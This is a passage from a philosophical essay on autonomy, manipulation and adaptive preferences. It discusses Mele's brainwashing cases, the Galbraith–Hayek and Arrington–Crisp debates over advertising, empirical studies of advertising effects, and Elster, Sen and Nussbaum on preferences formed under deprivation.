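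A structuralist might reply that a real Beth would not remain Ann's psychological twin for long. She would remember loving her evenings at home and wonder what had happened to her, and this unease would be a structural difference between them. That is probably true of any brainwashing people could carry out. But this reply makes Beth's autonomy depend on how clumsy the brainwashers were, and more skilful brainwashers seem to harm her no less.

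### Mele's historical condition

In Mele's 1995 theory, a person does not hold an attitude autonomously if it is "compelled*" (the asterisk marks a technical sense). According to Killmister's summary in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, an attitude is compelled* when it meets four conditions.

1. The person has it because of an outside force, and not through her own critical reflection and judgement.
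2. She cannot get rid of it or weaken it, short of some extraordinary change in her circumstances.
3. She did not arrange the process herself. Odysseus, who had his crew restrain him while they passed the Sirens, is therefore not a victim of compulsion*.
4. She does not have, and did not have earlier, other attitudes that would support her endorsing it, unless those were compelled* too.

Beth meets the first and third clauses, and probably the others if the brainwashers were thorough. Ines's case is less clear. She absorbed the advertisers' standard when she was nine and had little capacity to judge it, so the first clause seems to fit. The second may not, because some people stop caring about big houses after an illness or after owning one. If Ines could talk herself out of her view, it isn't compelled*, however she acquired it.

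Killmister objects that the condition covers too much. Parents teach small children to care about reasons and evidence before the children can assess the reasons for doing so, and by adulthood few people could shed that attitude. The fourth clause was meant to exempt cases where the grown child endorses what she learned, but she can only endorse it by using the respect for evidence that her parents instilled, which is itself compelled*. In Killmister's example, Julie's parents took care to teach her that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks. When Julie's partner says that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts, she thinks it over and leaves him. Killmister argues that, on Mele's condition, Julie is not acting autonomously, even though she is reasoning critically.

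This is a serious problem for a condition that considers each attitude by its origins alone. One way to soften it is to consider also what happens after the attitude is acquired. *Beyond History* argues that a person must both acquire and maintain a value autonomously. She must stay willing and able to review it in the light of new evidence, and be able to give it up if the review goes against it. That doesn't answer Killmister's objection, but Julie's upbringing gave her this willingness and ability, while a frightening religious upbringing of the kind Mele discusses, with vivid descriptions of hell for anyone who doubts, takes them away.

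### Agents without a past

Mele's later work concerns moral responsibility, which is related to autonomy but different from it. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a narrower condition. A person does not act freely, and is not responsible for what he does, if:

1. for years, until manipulators got hold of him, his values prevented him from even wanting to do such a thing;
2. he was morally responsible for having those values;
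3. very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that the action attracted him; and
4. as a result, either he cannot bring himself to do anything else, or he can do so only because of other implanted values that are nothing like the ones he lost.

It best fits the case of someone who has worked hard to become exceptionally kind and then wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer.

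Mele's requirement is negative, because it asks only that a person lack a certain kind of history. He frames it this way because of two imaginary cases. Athena is magically created as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values, and can shed any value she likes. "Minutelings" are cloned bodies that technicians keep unconscious for years and then give a copy of a real person's mind, including false memories, for the one minute they have to live. If responsibility required a past of the right kind, no such being could be responsible for its first action. Mele isn't sure that Athena is possible, or that a minuteling would be responsible for anything, but he doesn't need to settle either question because neither being has had any values erased.

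That caution limits how far the condition applies to ordinary people. The advertisements influenced Ines slowly, and she had no long-standing values about success for them to overturn. Mele's condition therefore does not apply to her, though another historical condition might. Mele acknowledges this limit in the case of Mike, a badly behaved child whom manipulators turn into a kind boy overnight. Mike is too young to have been responsible for his old values, so he doesn't meet the second clause, yet Mele is strongly disinclined to give him credit for being kind the next morning.

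### History as a matter of degree

Some structuralists accept that manipulated people are fully responsible. Cyr discusses two in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Manuel Vargas considers a Beth who has evil values for a single day, and thinks she is responsible for any evil she does that day. David Brink imagines a woman, Fig, who has paranoid delusions about a Professor Plum but is too ill to act on them. Manipulation makes her able to respond to reasons, and she kills him. Brink thinks she has no more excuse than someone who had always been able to respond to reasons. His case is a good answer to the view that manipulation always excuses. It helps less with Beth, because manipulation gave Fig an ability she lacked but took from Beth values she had spent years working out.

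Cyr takes a middle position, that a person's history can reduce her responsibility but cannot by itself remove it. Everyone who is responsible for anything was once a child who did the first thing she was responsible for, and the character she acted from was a matter of luck. If that child can be responsible despite her luck, then so can Beth, who is in much the same position the morning after. But luck reduces control, and Beth has less control over what she does than Ann, who helped form her own character. So Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann. She will become more responsible as she reflects on her new values and reshapes them.

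Mele replies that children are not in Beth's position, because they have had some control over their values by learning from the consequences of their actions. Cyr answers that if a child wasn't responsible for the changes in her values, it doesn't matter whether her own behaviour or somebody else's caused them. Mele's best evidence against this is the case of another little boy, Mickey, who is kind until manipulators give him a rascal's values. It would seem unfair to blame Mickey for being nasty to his playmate the next day. But Cyr could say that Mickey is only slightly to blame, which would explain the sense of unfairness nearly as well.

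Cyr is more convincing about weak influences. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has given up snacks but gives in to an urge for one about one day in ten. As a joke, someone flashes him a subliminal message that causes an ordinary, medium-strength urge, and he eats a snack. Mele thinks Carl is plausibly still responsible. If the message were gradually made stronger, Carl would eventually be as helpless as Beth, but it is hard to believe that his responsibility would vanish all at once. Nearly everything that shapes people's values in ordinary life lies between Carl's message and Beth's brainwashing. Killmister argues that autonomy also comes in degrees, so we should ask how autonomous somebody is rather than whether she is. Ines would find that question much easier to answer honestly.

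### Learning where a value came from

John Christman, an American philosopher, judges whether a value is a person's own by how she herself responds to the way it developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, a value fails his 1991 test if she resisted its development while attending to the process, or would have resisted if she had attended to it. It fails his 2009 version if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how it developed, either by judging it badly or by reacting against it emotionally. She must also be in a fit state to reflect, and not in an uncontrollable rage or on hallucinogenic drugs. Suppose a woman wants a slice of cheesecake, then discovers that a hypnotist gave her the desire. If the discovery puts her off wanting it, the desire wasn't autonomous.

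The two versions of the test can give different results for Beth. The old Beth would certainly have resisted if she had known what the dean was doing, so her new values fail the 1991 test. The new Beth might thank him if she found out. She has no competing values left that would make her object, so she may well pass the 2009 test. The 1991 test doesn't help with Ines either, because at nine she had no view about success that could have led her to resist.

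Paul Benson raised this sort of objection against Christman in 1991. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched it happen, because they have shaped the attitudes she would use to judge their influence.

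Killmister thinks this objection relies on an idea its supporters reject, that the student has a true self beneath her upbringing, untouched by society. If the fashion industry has shaped only some of her values, the student can compare its norms with the rest and try to bring them into reflective equilibrium. If the norms survive that, they have plausibly become her own. If other people have shaped all of her values, then either those values make up who she is, or we must look for a hidden self that nobody has shaped. Killmister accepts the first option, though she thinks autonomy requires more than this kind of reflective endorsement.

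This seems right about the extreme case but is less reassuring about the student, because the comparison helps only if she makes it, and people seldom examine a norm that feels to them like a fact. Christman gives the person's own view a lot of weight. He says that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. But unlike the student, that person would have chosen the process in advance.

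Ben Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) offers a different test. It argues that covert influence undermines autonomy, where an influence is covert if the person is *necessarily* unaware that it explains her preference. Aesop's fox, who stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, could hardly go on despising them while believing that this was the reason. Someone who deliberately trains herself to prefer what she can have knows what she is doing, so the influence isn't covert. Colburn's test avoids Benson's objection because it doesn't depend on whether the person would approve of the process. The student might approve of the fashion industry's influence on her and still be unable to keep her standards while thinking, "I believe this only because it sells cosmetics." But many influences still work when people know about them. People raised in a religion, for example,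 usually know that their upbringing explains their faith, and go on believing. If Ines can say the same about the advertisements, then on this test they did not influence her covertly, though they may still have affected her autonomy in some other way.

### Norms, self-worth and power

All of these theories are neutral about content, so a person could autonomously value anything, including her own subservience. Many feminist philosophers like this neutrality because it protects women from outsiders who think they know better. Others find it hard to accept in cases like Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his career, and gladly treats her own interests as less important than his. She seems to have no doubts about this, so Frankfurt would have to call her preference her own.

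Natalie Stoljar limits the content of autonomous preferences. On her account, a woman's decision isn't autonomous if she acts on a false and oppressive norm, such as that motherhood makes her worth more. Killmister objects that this defines autonomy as the absence of such norms without explaining how they interfere with self-government. David Enoch avoids part of this difficulty by looking for injustice in a preference's causes instead of falsehood in its content. Stoljar's account also puts Ines's friend back where she started, because she would have to know whether the view of wealth is true before she could tell whether it is Ines's own.

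Benson later focused on how a person regards herself. He describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him, and medical opinion supports him, so she comes to believe that she is not competent to answer for what she does. She can still reason well, but Benson thinks that she has lost her autonomy along with her sense of her own worth. In later work he says that autonomous people claim the authority to speak for their actions. Killmister's counterexample is a story from the hypnotist Albert Moll. A man under hypnosis is told that after he wakes he should wrap a flowerpot in a cloth, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. He does so and explains that the plant looked cold, that the sofa was near the fire, and that he bowed because he was pleased with his idea. He speaks for his actions with complete confidence.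 Benson deals with such cases by adding further conditions, such as the absence of mind control, but then those conditions, more than the claim to speak for one's actions, seem to determine who counts as autonomous.

Marina Oshana argues that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as her mind. An autonomous person has real power over the important matters in her life. A medieval serf lacks this power because the lord of the manor controls his everyday affairs, and the serf would still lack it if he had thought carefully about serfdom and approved of it. Theories like hers, which make relationships and social conditions part of autonomy, are called relational. Oshana's theory is plausible as an account of who runs a person's life. It is less useful for deciding whether a person's values are his own, since a serf's love for his children and his God might be entirely his.

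### What she holds and what is her own

The morning after the brainwashing, a colleague asks Beth what matters most in life, and she says philosophy. She is calm, she knows what the work is like, and she gains nothing by saying so. She holds this value, though on Mele's theory she does not hold it autonomously. She will stay late and turn down invitations, and a colleague who predicts this from her answer will be right about as often as he would be with Ann. Her answer is as strong evidence of what she values now as Ann's answer is of what Ann values. Mele's argument depends on Beth valuing philosophy in his sense, which requires only that she is motivated towards it and believes it to be good. If she didn't, she would not be Ann's psychological twin and the case would not support his argument.

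A defect in a person's autonomy therefore does not necessarily make their judgement poor evidence of their values. A judgement can also be poor evidence when the person's autonomy is intact. When Ines misreports her values at the developer's lunch, those values may be entirely her own, even though her answer is a bad guide to them.

The two defects often occur together because the same pressure can cause both. Marilyn Friedman discusses women who stay with abusive husbands out of religious or moral conviction. She thinks such a choice can be autonomous if it reflects what the woman really cares about, but that choices made under coercion are less likely to reflect this reliably. An observer who sees that a woman is afraid still doesn't know whether fear has changed her values or only what she is willing to say.

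Whether an autonomy defect also weakens the evidence depends on what we mean by a person's values. If we mean her present attitudes, it doesn't. Beth wants to do philosophy, and her answer is good evidence that she wants to.

If we mean her settled commitments, structural defects matter directly. Frankfurt describes a man who loves his son and suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill him. The desire is real, but it horrifies him, and Frankfurt says the man doesn't really want to do it. Because he doesn't identify with the desire, it is very poor evidence of what he is committed to. A commitment's history matters less, mainly as a clue to whether it will last. Beth has had her new commitments for one night. In one of Mele's versions of the story, she has lived with her new values for a year and come to embrace them as part of an outlook that supports what she has always valued most, which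 the brainwashing left untouched. By then nobody could reasonably doubt her commitment to them.

If a person's values are what she would endorse on reflection, then Christman's test closely connects whether a value is autonomous with whether her judgement is evidence of her values. Suppose Ines would be disgusted with her view of wealth if she fully understood how she came to hold it. Then on Christman's theory the view isn't autonomous, and for the same reason her stating it today is poor evidence of what she would endorse. This connection doesn't hold on Stoljar's and Oshana's theories. The student who would still endorse the fashion industry's norms after thinking about where they came from may lack autonomy on Stoljar's view, but her judgement is still good evidence of what she would endorse on reflection.

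Some people use "her values" more strictly, to mean only the values that are her own. Christman says that almost any assessment of a person's welfare presumes that her preferences and values are, in some important sense, hers. For a guardian who accepts this, an autonomy defect is decisive. Even if Beth sincerely repeated her answer every day, that would not show that her love of long hours was autonomous, because she would give the same answer whether that love came from years of reflection or from the dean. The guardian would need other evidence to find out, and would then have to decide whether to spend her money on the life she wants now or on the one she had chosen for herself.

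## Do wants created by advertising count for less?

Real companies, like Beth's imaginary dean, pay specialists to change what people want. Economists usually treat the resulting wants like any others. If Ines wants a big house and gets one, they count her as better off, whether the want came from her grandmother or a commercial. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked this approach in *The Affluent Society*, his 1958 book about rich countries.

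### Galbraith's argument

In his chapter *The Dependence Effect* (1958), Galbraith asks why people in countries that already have plenty still think it urgent to produce more. He argues roughly as follows.

1. Producing more is urgent only if it satisfies urgent wants.
2. A want is urgent only if it is "original with" the person who has it. In particular, the production that satisfies the want must not also have created it.
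3. As a society gets richer, production creates more and more of its wants. This happens passively when people see what their neighbours have bought and want the same, and actively when producers advertise.
4. So satisfying those wants cannot be what makes production urgent.
5. So nobody can assume that people are better off when their society produces more.

Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants come to depend on production. The entry on him in Econlib, an online economics library, notes that many readers took the book for an attack on showy spending, although he thought there was "an admirable case" for satisfying even wants with bizarre or immoral origins. If demons visited a man every morning and gave him a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, Galbraith would gladly help him find some. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them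 up further, he might wonder whether he needed more shirts or fewer demons.

Galbraith also imagines a kind man who collects money for hospital beds and doesn't notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full. This example counts against step 2. Someone the doctor has just knocked down needs a bed as urgently as any other patient, even though the doctor can't claim credit for treating her.

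The argument is better without step 2. A want that production created may matter as much as any other once somebody has it, but satisfying it may only undo the harm of creating it. Suppose Ines was content in her flat until advertisements made her ashamed of it. If buying the house only removes the shame, she is as content as she was before, but with less money. If the house also gives her a garden she comes to love, she is better off than before. Whether she ends up better off depends on what she gets from the house, and we can't tell that from the origin of the want alone.

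Galbraith also makes a weaker argument, that a want can't be very urgent if advertisers can create it, because a hungry man never needs an advertisement to tell him that he wants food. But a man with dangerously high blood pressure may feel well and need a lot of persuading to take his pills.

### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied three years later in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepts much of step 3. He thinks people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he rejects step 2, because if learned wants were unimportant, all of human culture would be too. Nobody wanted novels before there were any. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature.

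This refutes step 2 as Galbraith wrote it, but it is a weaker objection to the version about credit. People who learn to love Austen can enjoy something they couldn't enjoy before, which is more than relief from a craving that their school gave them. The same is true of many ordinary goods, but less clearly of goods that people buy for status. Galbraith takes an idea from John Maynard Keynes, that the need to keep up with other people may be insatiable because it rises with the general level. If everyone on Ines's street adds a storey, no house stands out more than it did. Hayek answers that such wants are an extreme type, and that most of what civilised people want is neither innate nor a matter of status. He may well be right, but Ines's want is of that extreme type.

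Hayek defends learned wants without distinguishing between a teacher and a seller. A car company profits if Ines wants a car, and a critic could accept everything Hayek says about novels and still distrust the company. Hayek comes closest to addressing this when he admits that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thinks no producer can, because each competes with all the others and consumers also learn from one another. The producers' uncoordinated efforts are therefore only one part of the environment that shapes tastes.

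This is a good answer if the question is which car Ines will buy, since rival companies pull her in different directions. But they all want her to think that a new car is worth having, and hardly any company makes money by telling her that her old one is good enough. Competition doesn't cancel out that shared message, even if nobody planned it.

Novelists also make money from novels, so the seller's interest does not by itself discredit the want, but it does affect whether the message depends on the truth. A teacher who saw Trollope bore every class would probably stop recommending him, but a company will go on recommending whatever sells. Sales often depend on quality, though, and the economist Phillip Nelson used this to defend advertising. He argued that it wouldn't pay to advertise a bad product heavily, so heavy advertising is a sign of a good one, and even people who buy it for a silly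 reason get their money's worth. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the advertising would be more probable if the product were good than if it were bad.

Nelson's argument works best for things like steak sauce, which people can taste and then stop buying. It works much less well for an idea of success. Ines has judged her life by the advertisers' standard since she was nine, and she can't easily try another for a week to compare.

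### Arrington and Crisp

Galbraith and Hayek were arguing about economic policy. In the 1980s, two philosophers debated whether advertising violates people's autonomy. Robert Arrington concluded in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982) that it seldom does. Roger Crisp replied in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987) that persuasive advertising always does. He uses the term for repetition, subliminal messages and "puffery", which uses suggestive words and pictures to link a product with people's unconscious wishes for power, status or sex. He doesn't think informative advertising overrides autonomy. If he reads about a clothes sale and buys a jacket he likes, the decision is still his.

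They disagree first about which desires are a person's own. Arrington, following Frankfurt, counts a desire as a person's own if the person approves of having it. A commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a hair dye, makes him want to look young again, and he is happy to want this. He disowns his desire for a steak sauce whose name he has memorized from its endless commercials. He thinks that people rarely disown a desire in this way, because they keep buying the same things without regret.

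Crisp replies that many of us also have a strong desire not to be manipulated without our knowledge and for no good reason. Anyone who has it would reject a desire that came purely from persuasive advertising. He adds that repeat purchases might only show how well the advertising worked. He is right about that, but he also says that if some people claim not to mind manipulation, their claim may itself be evidence of profound manipulation. If so, nothing a contented customer said could count against his view.

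They also disagree about whether these desires are rational. Revlon sold a cosmetic called Pongo Peach as an "adventure in paradise". Arrington says that buyers want a feeling of adventure, that the feeling is real, and that people who don't get it won't buy again. Crisp answers that nobody could say she bought it because an advertisement had linked it to her unconscious desire for adventure. Perhaps nobody would put it that way, but plenty of people would say that a bright lipstick makes them feel adventurous. Crisp allows that an actor may manipulate an audience through body language they don't consciously notice, because they accept this as part of the entertainment. Some people seem to enjoy advertisements in much the same way.

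Arrington says that people act freely if they can give reasons that justify the act in their own minds. He would call it compulsion if a man bought a Mazda sports car knowing that his family would go short of food, but most buyers are not in that position. Crisp imagines that an evil genius has put electrodes in his brain and makes him dance a jig. Crisp would explain that he was dancing because he enjoys it, and Arrington would have to call him free. This is a serious problem for Arrington's definition, but it matters little for advertising unless advertisements work like electrodes. Crisp's most extreme example, which Arrington also describes, is a New Jersey cinema that reportedly flashed messages too briefly for anyone to notice and then sold far more ice cream. Timothy Aylsworth (2022), in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, points out that nobody has managed to replicate the result, and quotes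 psychologists who call the study a hoax.

The last disagreement is about control. For Arrington, one person controls another's behaviour if three things are true:

1. She intends him to act in a certain way.
2. Her intention is effective in bringing the action about.
3. She intends to ensure that all the conditions necessary for the action are in place.

Advertisers generally don't meet the third condition, because they rely on desires people already have, such as the desire to be young or powerful. Crisp objects that the evil genius could also control someone through an existing desire, perhaps for power. He proposes that controlling people means causing them to act for reasons they couldn't accept as good. On this definition, a liberal education isn't control, because students can learn where their beliefs came from and still hold them.

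Crisp has the better definition, but Arrington concedes in a footnote that advertisers control their customers if they intentionally mould people's basic desires, rather than just attach products to desires people already have. Whether advertisers controlled Ines therefore depends on what they changed. They may have taught a child who already wanted admiration that a big house would bring it, or they may have taught her to value wealth for itself.

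### Manipulation that people would accept

Aylsworth thinks Crisp condemns too much. In one example, Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking, so she goes to a hypnotist and sincerely says that she doesn't mind what methods he uses. He succeeds by exploiting one of her unconscious fears. Aylsworth argues that Crisp's theory implies that the hypnotist has undermined her autonomy, which is hard to believe.

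Aylsworth's other two examples involve social media. One site detects Maya's unconscious fears and shows her news stories and advertisements that feed them, until she buys things she doesn't need. Another site asks Ricardo what kind of news he wants, and he says he would like a wide range of opinions, but in practice he sticks to a few partisan outlets. The site detects his unconscious desire for sex appeal and shows him advertisements hinting that well-read people are attractive. He starts to read more widely, and says he does so because he enjoys it.

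Both sites bypass their users' reasoning. Aylsworth distinguishes them with Christman's 1991 test. Maya would have resisted if she had noticed what the site was doing. Ricardo might not have, because the site was helping him do something he had asked for. Aylsworth doesn't insist that Ricardo would accept the method. The possibility that someone would is enough to show that persuasive advertising can be compatible with autonomy and might sometimes support it. His revision also fits Crisp's wording, since Crisp objects only to manipulation "for no good reason".

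Samantha's case is more convincing than Ricardo's. She agreed to hypnosis, whereas Ricardo only stated a goal, and the site pursued it by encouraging him to believe something that may be false. He might reasonably feel that it had made a fool of him. Aylsworth also admits that approving of the method isn't enough. Someone might welcome an app that nags her to exercise, but if she wants to exercise only because others have given her an unrealistic idea of how her body should look, she needs to ask whether she accepts that influence too.

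Very little of today's advertising would be excusable under Aylsworth's theory. He thinks most consumers would not accept a company's profit as a good reason for manipulating their desires, so he still calls present-day advertising "deeply objectionable".

The cases also show which of a person's responses an observer should trust. Ricardo's answer to the questionnaire is fairly good evidence that he values hearing different opinions, because he gave it before the site began to influence him. His reading habits afterwards are much poorer evidence, since he would have read the same articles if he cared only about being attractive.

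### How much advertising changes what people buy

Both sides in this debate tend to assume that advertising works. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) measured how well it works for 288 established brands of packaged goods by matching television advertising from 2010 to 2014 with weekly sales in more than 12,000 American shops. Companies advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy, so the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between shops, the season, and national changes from month to month. Much of the remaining variation in advertising came from chance conditions in the advertising market, such as which slots a local station still had for sale.

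The results are elasticities. An elasticity of 0.1 means that 1 per cent more advertising raises present and future sales by a total of 0.1 per cent. The last column of the table applies each elasticity to a brand that doubles its advertising.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Extra sales from doubling advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of earlier published studies, average | above 0.15 | more than 11% |
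| Experiments on households, 1982–88, average for established products | 0.05 | about 3.5% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, average brand | 0.023 | about 1.6% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, median brand | 0.014 | about 1% |

In the 1980s, researchers used cable television to show different amounts of advertising to randomly chosen households. Random assignment makes these experiments a valuable check on the later study by Shapiro and colleagues, but each test had at most about 3,000 households, too few to detect small effects reliably. The older published studies give much higher figures, perhaps partly because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Shapiro and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero for two thirds of the brands they studied. Their median was almost the same when they compared only shops near the borders between television markets, where similar customers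 on either side see different amounts of advertising.

For more than 80 per cent of the brands, an average week's advertising cost more than it earned. Compared with not advertising at all, the whole schedule paid for itself for only about a third of brands. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may rely on bad estimates, or fear for their careers if someone shows that the advertising loses money. The findings are a problem for Nelson's argument, which assumes that companies advertise heavily only when it pays. They support Hayek's claim that no producer can determine what people want, at least for familiar brands, though new products may be different.

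Small short-run effects are compatible with strong tastes that form slowly. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied people who had moved within the United States. If someone who has moved can buy the same brands at the same prices as her neighbours, but still tends to buy those popular where she grew up, the likely explanation is her past. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that brand preferences are highly persistent and explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

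Those preferences came from everything people had experienced where they used to live, including advertising, what their parents bought and what the shops stocked, so the 40 per cent does not measure the effect of advertising alone. But the study shows that a taste can outlast the surroundings that produced it. Someone who still buys her childhood brand of coffee years after moving away really does prefer it, even if she would have preferred another brand had she grown up somewhere else.

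### From brands to values

Ines's view of success runs deeper than a brand preference, and some philosophers, several of whom Aylsworth describes, think that advertising does most of its harm at this level. Richard Lippke argues that advertising encourages people to accept a whole consumer lifestyle uncritically, so it isn't surprising that they approve of the particular desires it gives them. Andrew Sneddon worries that it makes people less able to reconsider their idea of a good life. Anne Cunningham objects that Sneddon asks too much, since by his standard almost any ideology, including Catholicism, would undermine autonomy. Aylsworth replies that what matters is whether a person came to the ideology autonomously. Crisp, too, ends by asking whether advertisers teach people to measure success by how much they consume.

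Whether advertising changes people's values is an empirical question, and studies of brands can't answer it. Advertising may persuade a million people to switch soup brands without changing their values, and commercials that sell no extra soup may still teach children that happy families live in large houses with gleaming kitchens.

The method that makes the television study reliable also prevents it from detecting this kind of influence. Shapiro and colleagues compared sales under more and less advertising, counting its effects for up to a year. They controlled for lasting differences between shops and for national changes, which also removed any effect that decades of advertising had had on everybody. If all the commercials together had made Americans care more about possessions, the estimates for each brand could look the same. The small elasticities are therefore not evidence either way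 about whether advertising has shaped Ines's values like this.

A direct test of whether advertising changes people's values would have to compare people who had seen very different amounts of it over many years, and measure what they thought a successful life needs. Finding that heavy viewers of commercial television are more materialistic wouldn't show that advertising made them so. People who already care about possessions may enjoy commercial television more, and parents who care about possessions may both leave the television on and pass on their values. A better study would compare similar towns that got commercial television in different years, although people in the later towns would still have seen advertisements in magazines and shop windows.

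Somebody who wants to know what Ines values can ask her why she wants the house, without waiting for such a study. If she says that people would respect her more, then she values respect, and the advertisements may only have given her a belief about how to get it. She could test that belief by thinking about the people she respects, such as her old schoolteacher, who lived in two rented rooms. If she says that she would want the house even if nobody thought better of her for it, the advertisers may have changed something more basic.

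## What do preferences formed under deprivation or oppression show?

Poverty and oppression can take away wants that people would otherwise have. Ines's old schoolteacher says she never wanted more than her two rented rooms. That may be true, or she may have wanted a house at twenty-five, concluded that she could never afford one on a teacher's salary, and gradually come to think that houses are more trouble than they are worth. An adaptive preference is one that has shifted to fit the options a person believes she has. Anyone who measures people's welfare by their preferences has to decide how to treat adaptive preferences, because people who have learned to want little seem to need little.

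### Elster's fox

The term comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) takes the fable of a hungry fox who finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, and uses it against the version of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him.

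In a preface to a later edition of *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton finds two objections to judging policies by whether they satisfy people's wants. If people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so a utilitarian would have no way to choose between policies. Satisfying an adapted want also doesn't seem good enough, because the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them.

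Elster objects to only some adjustments of this kind. He accepts what he calls character planning, in which people see that an option is closed and train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Holton remarks that "the fox is no Buddhist", because a blind drive changes his wants without his noticing. Blind adaptation also tends to go further than the situation requires, and it usually works by devaluing what is out of reach. Someone who plans her character can stop once she has adapted enough, and more often learns to see the good in what she has.

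It is harder to say exactly what separates adaptive preferences from character planning. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn finds several distinctions in Elster's book and rejects them all. Adaptation can't be bad just because it is unconscious, since nobody consciously decides to become hungry or sleepy. Elster also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while character planners are guided by preferences about their own preferences. But a wife who wants to have only obedient desires might unconsciously stifle her wish not to wash the dishes, and someone who is always hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food. Colburn instead separates the two with his test of covert influence, which the fox fails and a character planner passes. Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed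 covertly.

Even if Bruckner is right, an observer can still use the distinction. If the schoolteacher planned her character, she can probably say that she once wanted a house and explain how she stopped wanting one, whereas the fox can only say that the grapes are sour.

### Sen, Nussbaum and the contented poor

The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer it by describing how her family was doing. Sen rejects the conclusion, drawn by some writers, that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Women in the same society vary in how they see themselves, and politics or paid work outside the home can change their view quickly. Sen thinks of a household as people who cooperate to produce food and income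 but have conflicting interests in dividing them, and he argues that someone who values her own well-being less will tend to get a worse deal. The low value a woman places on her own welfare therefore contributes to her deprivation and also makes her answer a poor guide to it.

Sen also explains why deprived people might sincerely report being satisfied. They may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, or resigned to their fate. Taking pleasure in small mercies and wanting only what seems feasible protects them from disappointment. But an underfed woman who reports being satisfied is still underfed, so Sen prefers to judge well-being by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading, and appearing in public without shame. India had only 93 women for every 100 men, and Sen calculates that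 it would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's. A satisfaction survey would have missed this shortfall because it could have reached only the survivors.

Indian health surveys have since given more reason to distrust self-reports. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, note that such surveys rely on household members to say whether they feel sick, and that Sen and others have doubted whether the answers are comparable between populations. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently*, wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although life expectancy and death rates typically show that the poor are less healthy. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's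 reports of their own hypertension and lung disease with their diagnostic test results, and found that the reports substantially understated both diseases.

This supports Sen's distrust of self-reports, but it doesn't show that adaptation is the cause. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a woman who has never had hers measured may not know it is high. She might want treatment very much if she knew.

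The philosopher Martha Nussbaum talked to poor working women in India who stayed with husbands who beat them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was bad and painful, but that a woman who depended on a man simply had to endure it. Nussbaum concluded that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and drew up a list of central human capabilities that policy should aim at instead.

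Vasanti's own view, though, is quite a good guide to her well-being. Her idea of what a wife could expect had shrunk, but she hadn't come to like the beatings or think them harmless. Anyone who inferred from her staying that she didn't much mind them would have been wrong, and could have found that out by asking her. Unlike Sen's case, which is a reason to distrust what people say, hers is a reason to distrust inferences from what they put up with.

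### What is the preference a preference over?

Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that philosophers have often called a preference adaptive without asking which options it ranks. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she realises that she isn't talented enough to compose great music, she chooses philosophy. She preferred philosophy to law all along, so that preference hasn't adapted, though philosophers commonly offer cases like this as examples of adaptation. Her preference is adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above music, so that she would turn music down even if she could become a great composer. Similarly, a fox who admits that the grapes he can't reach are sweet and looks for other food has not adapted his preferences.

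Enoch also sets aside preferences that change because pursuing an option turns out to involve hardship or risk. If the fox could get the grapes only by risking a bad fall, he might sensibly leave them alone while still wishing he could have them without the danger.

These distinctions matter in one of Enoch's main examples, which he takes from John Stuart Mill. A woman in a nineteenth-century Mormon community agrees to become a man's third wife. She may prefer this to staying single in a community that looks down on unmarried women, or to leaving, which she knows would mean losing her family and friends. In either case her choice could be rational, and it doesn't show that she would rather be a third wife than an only wife.

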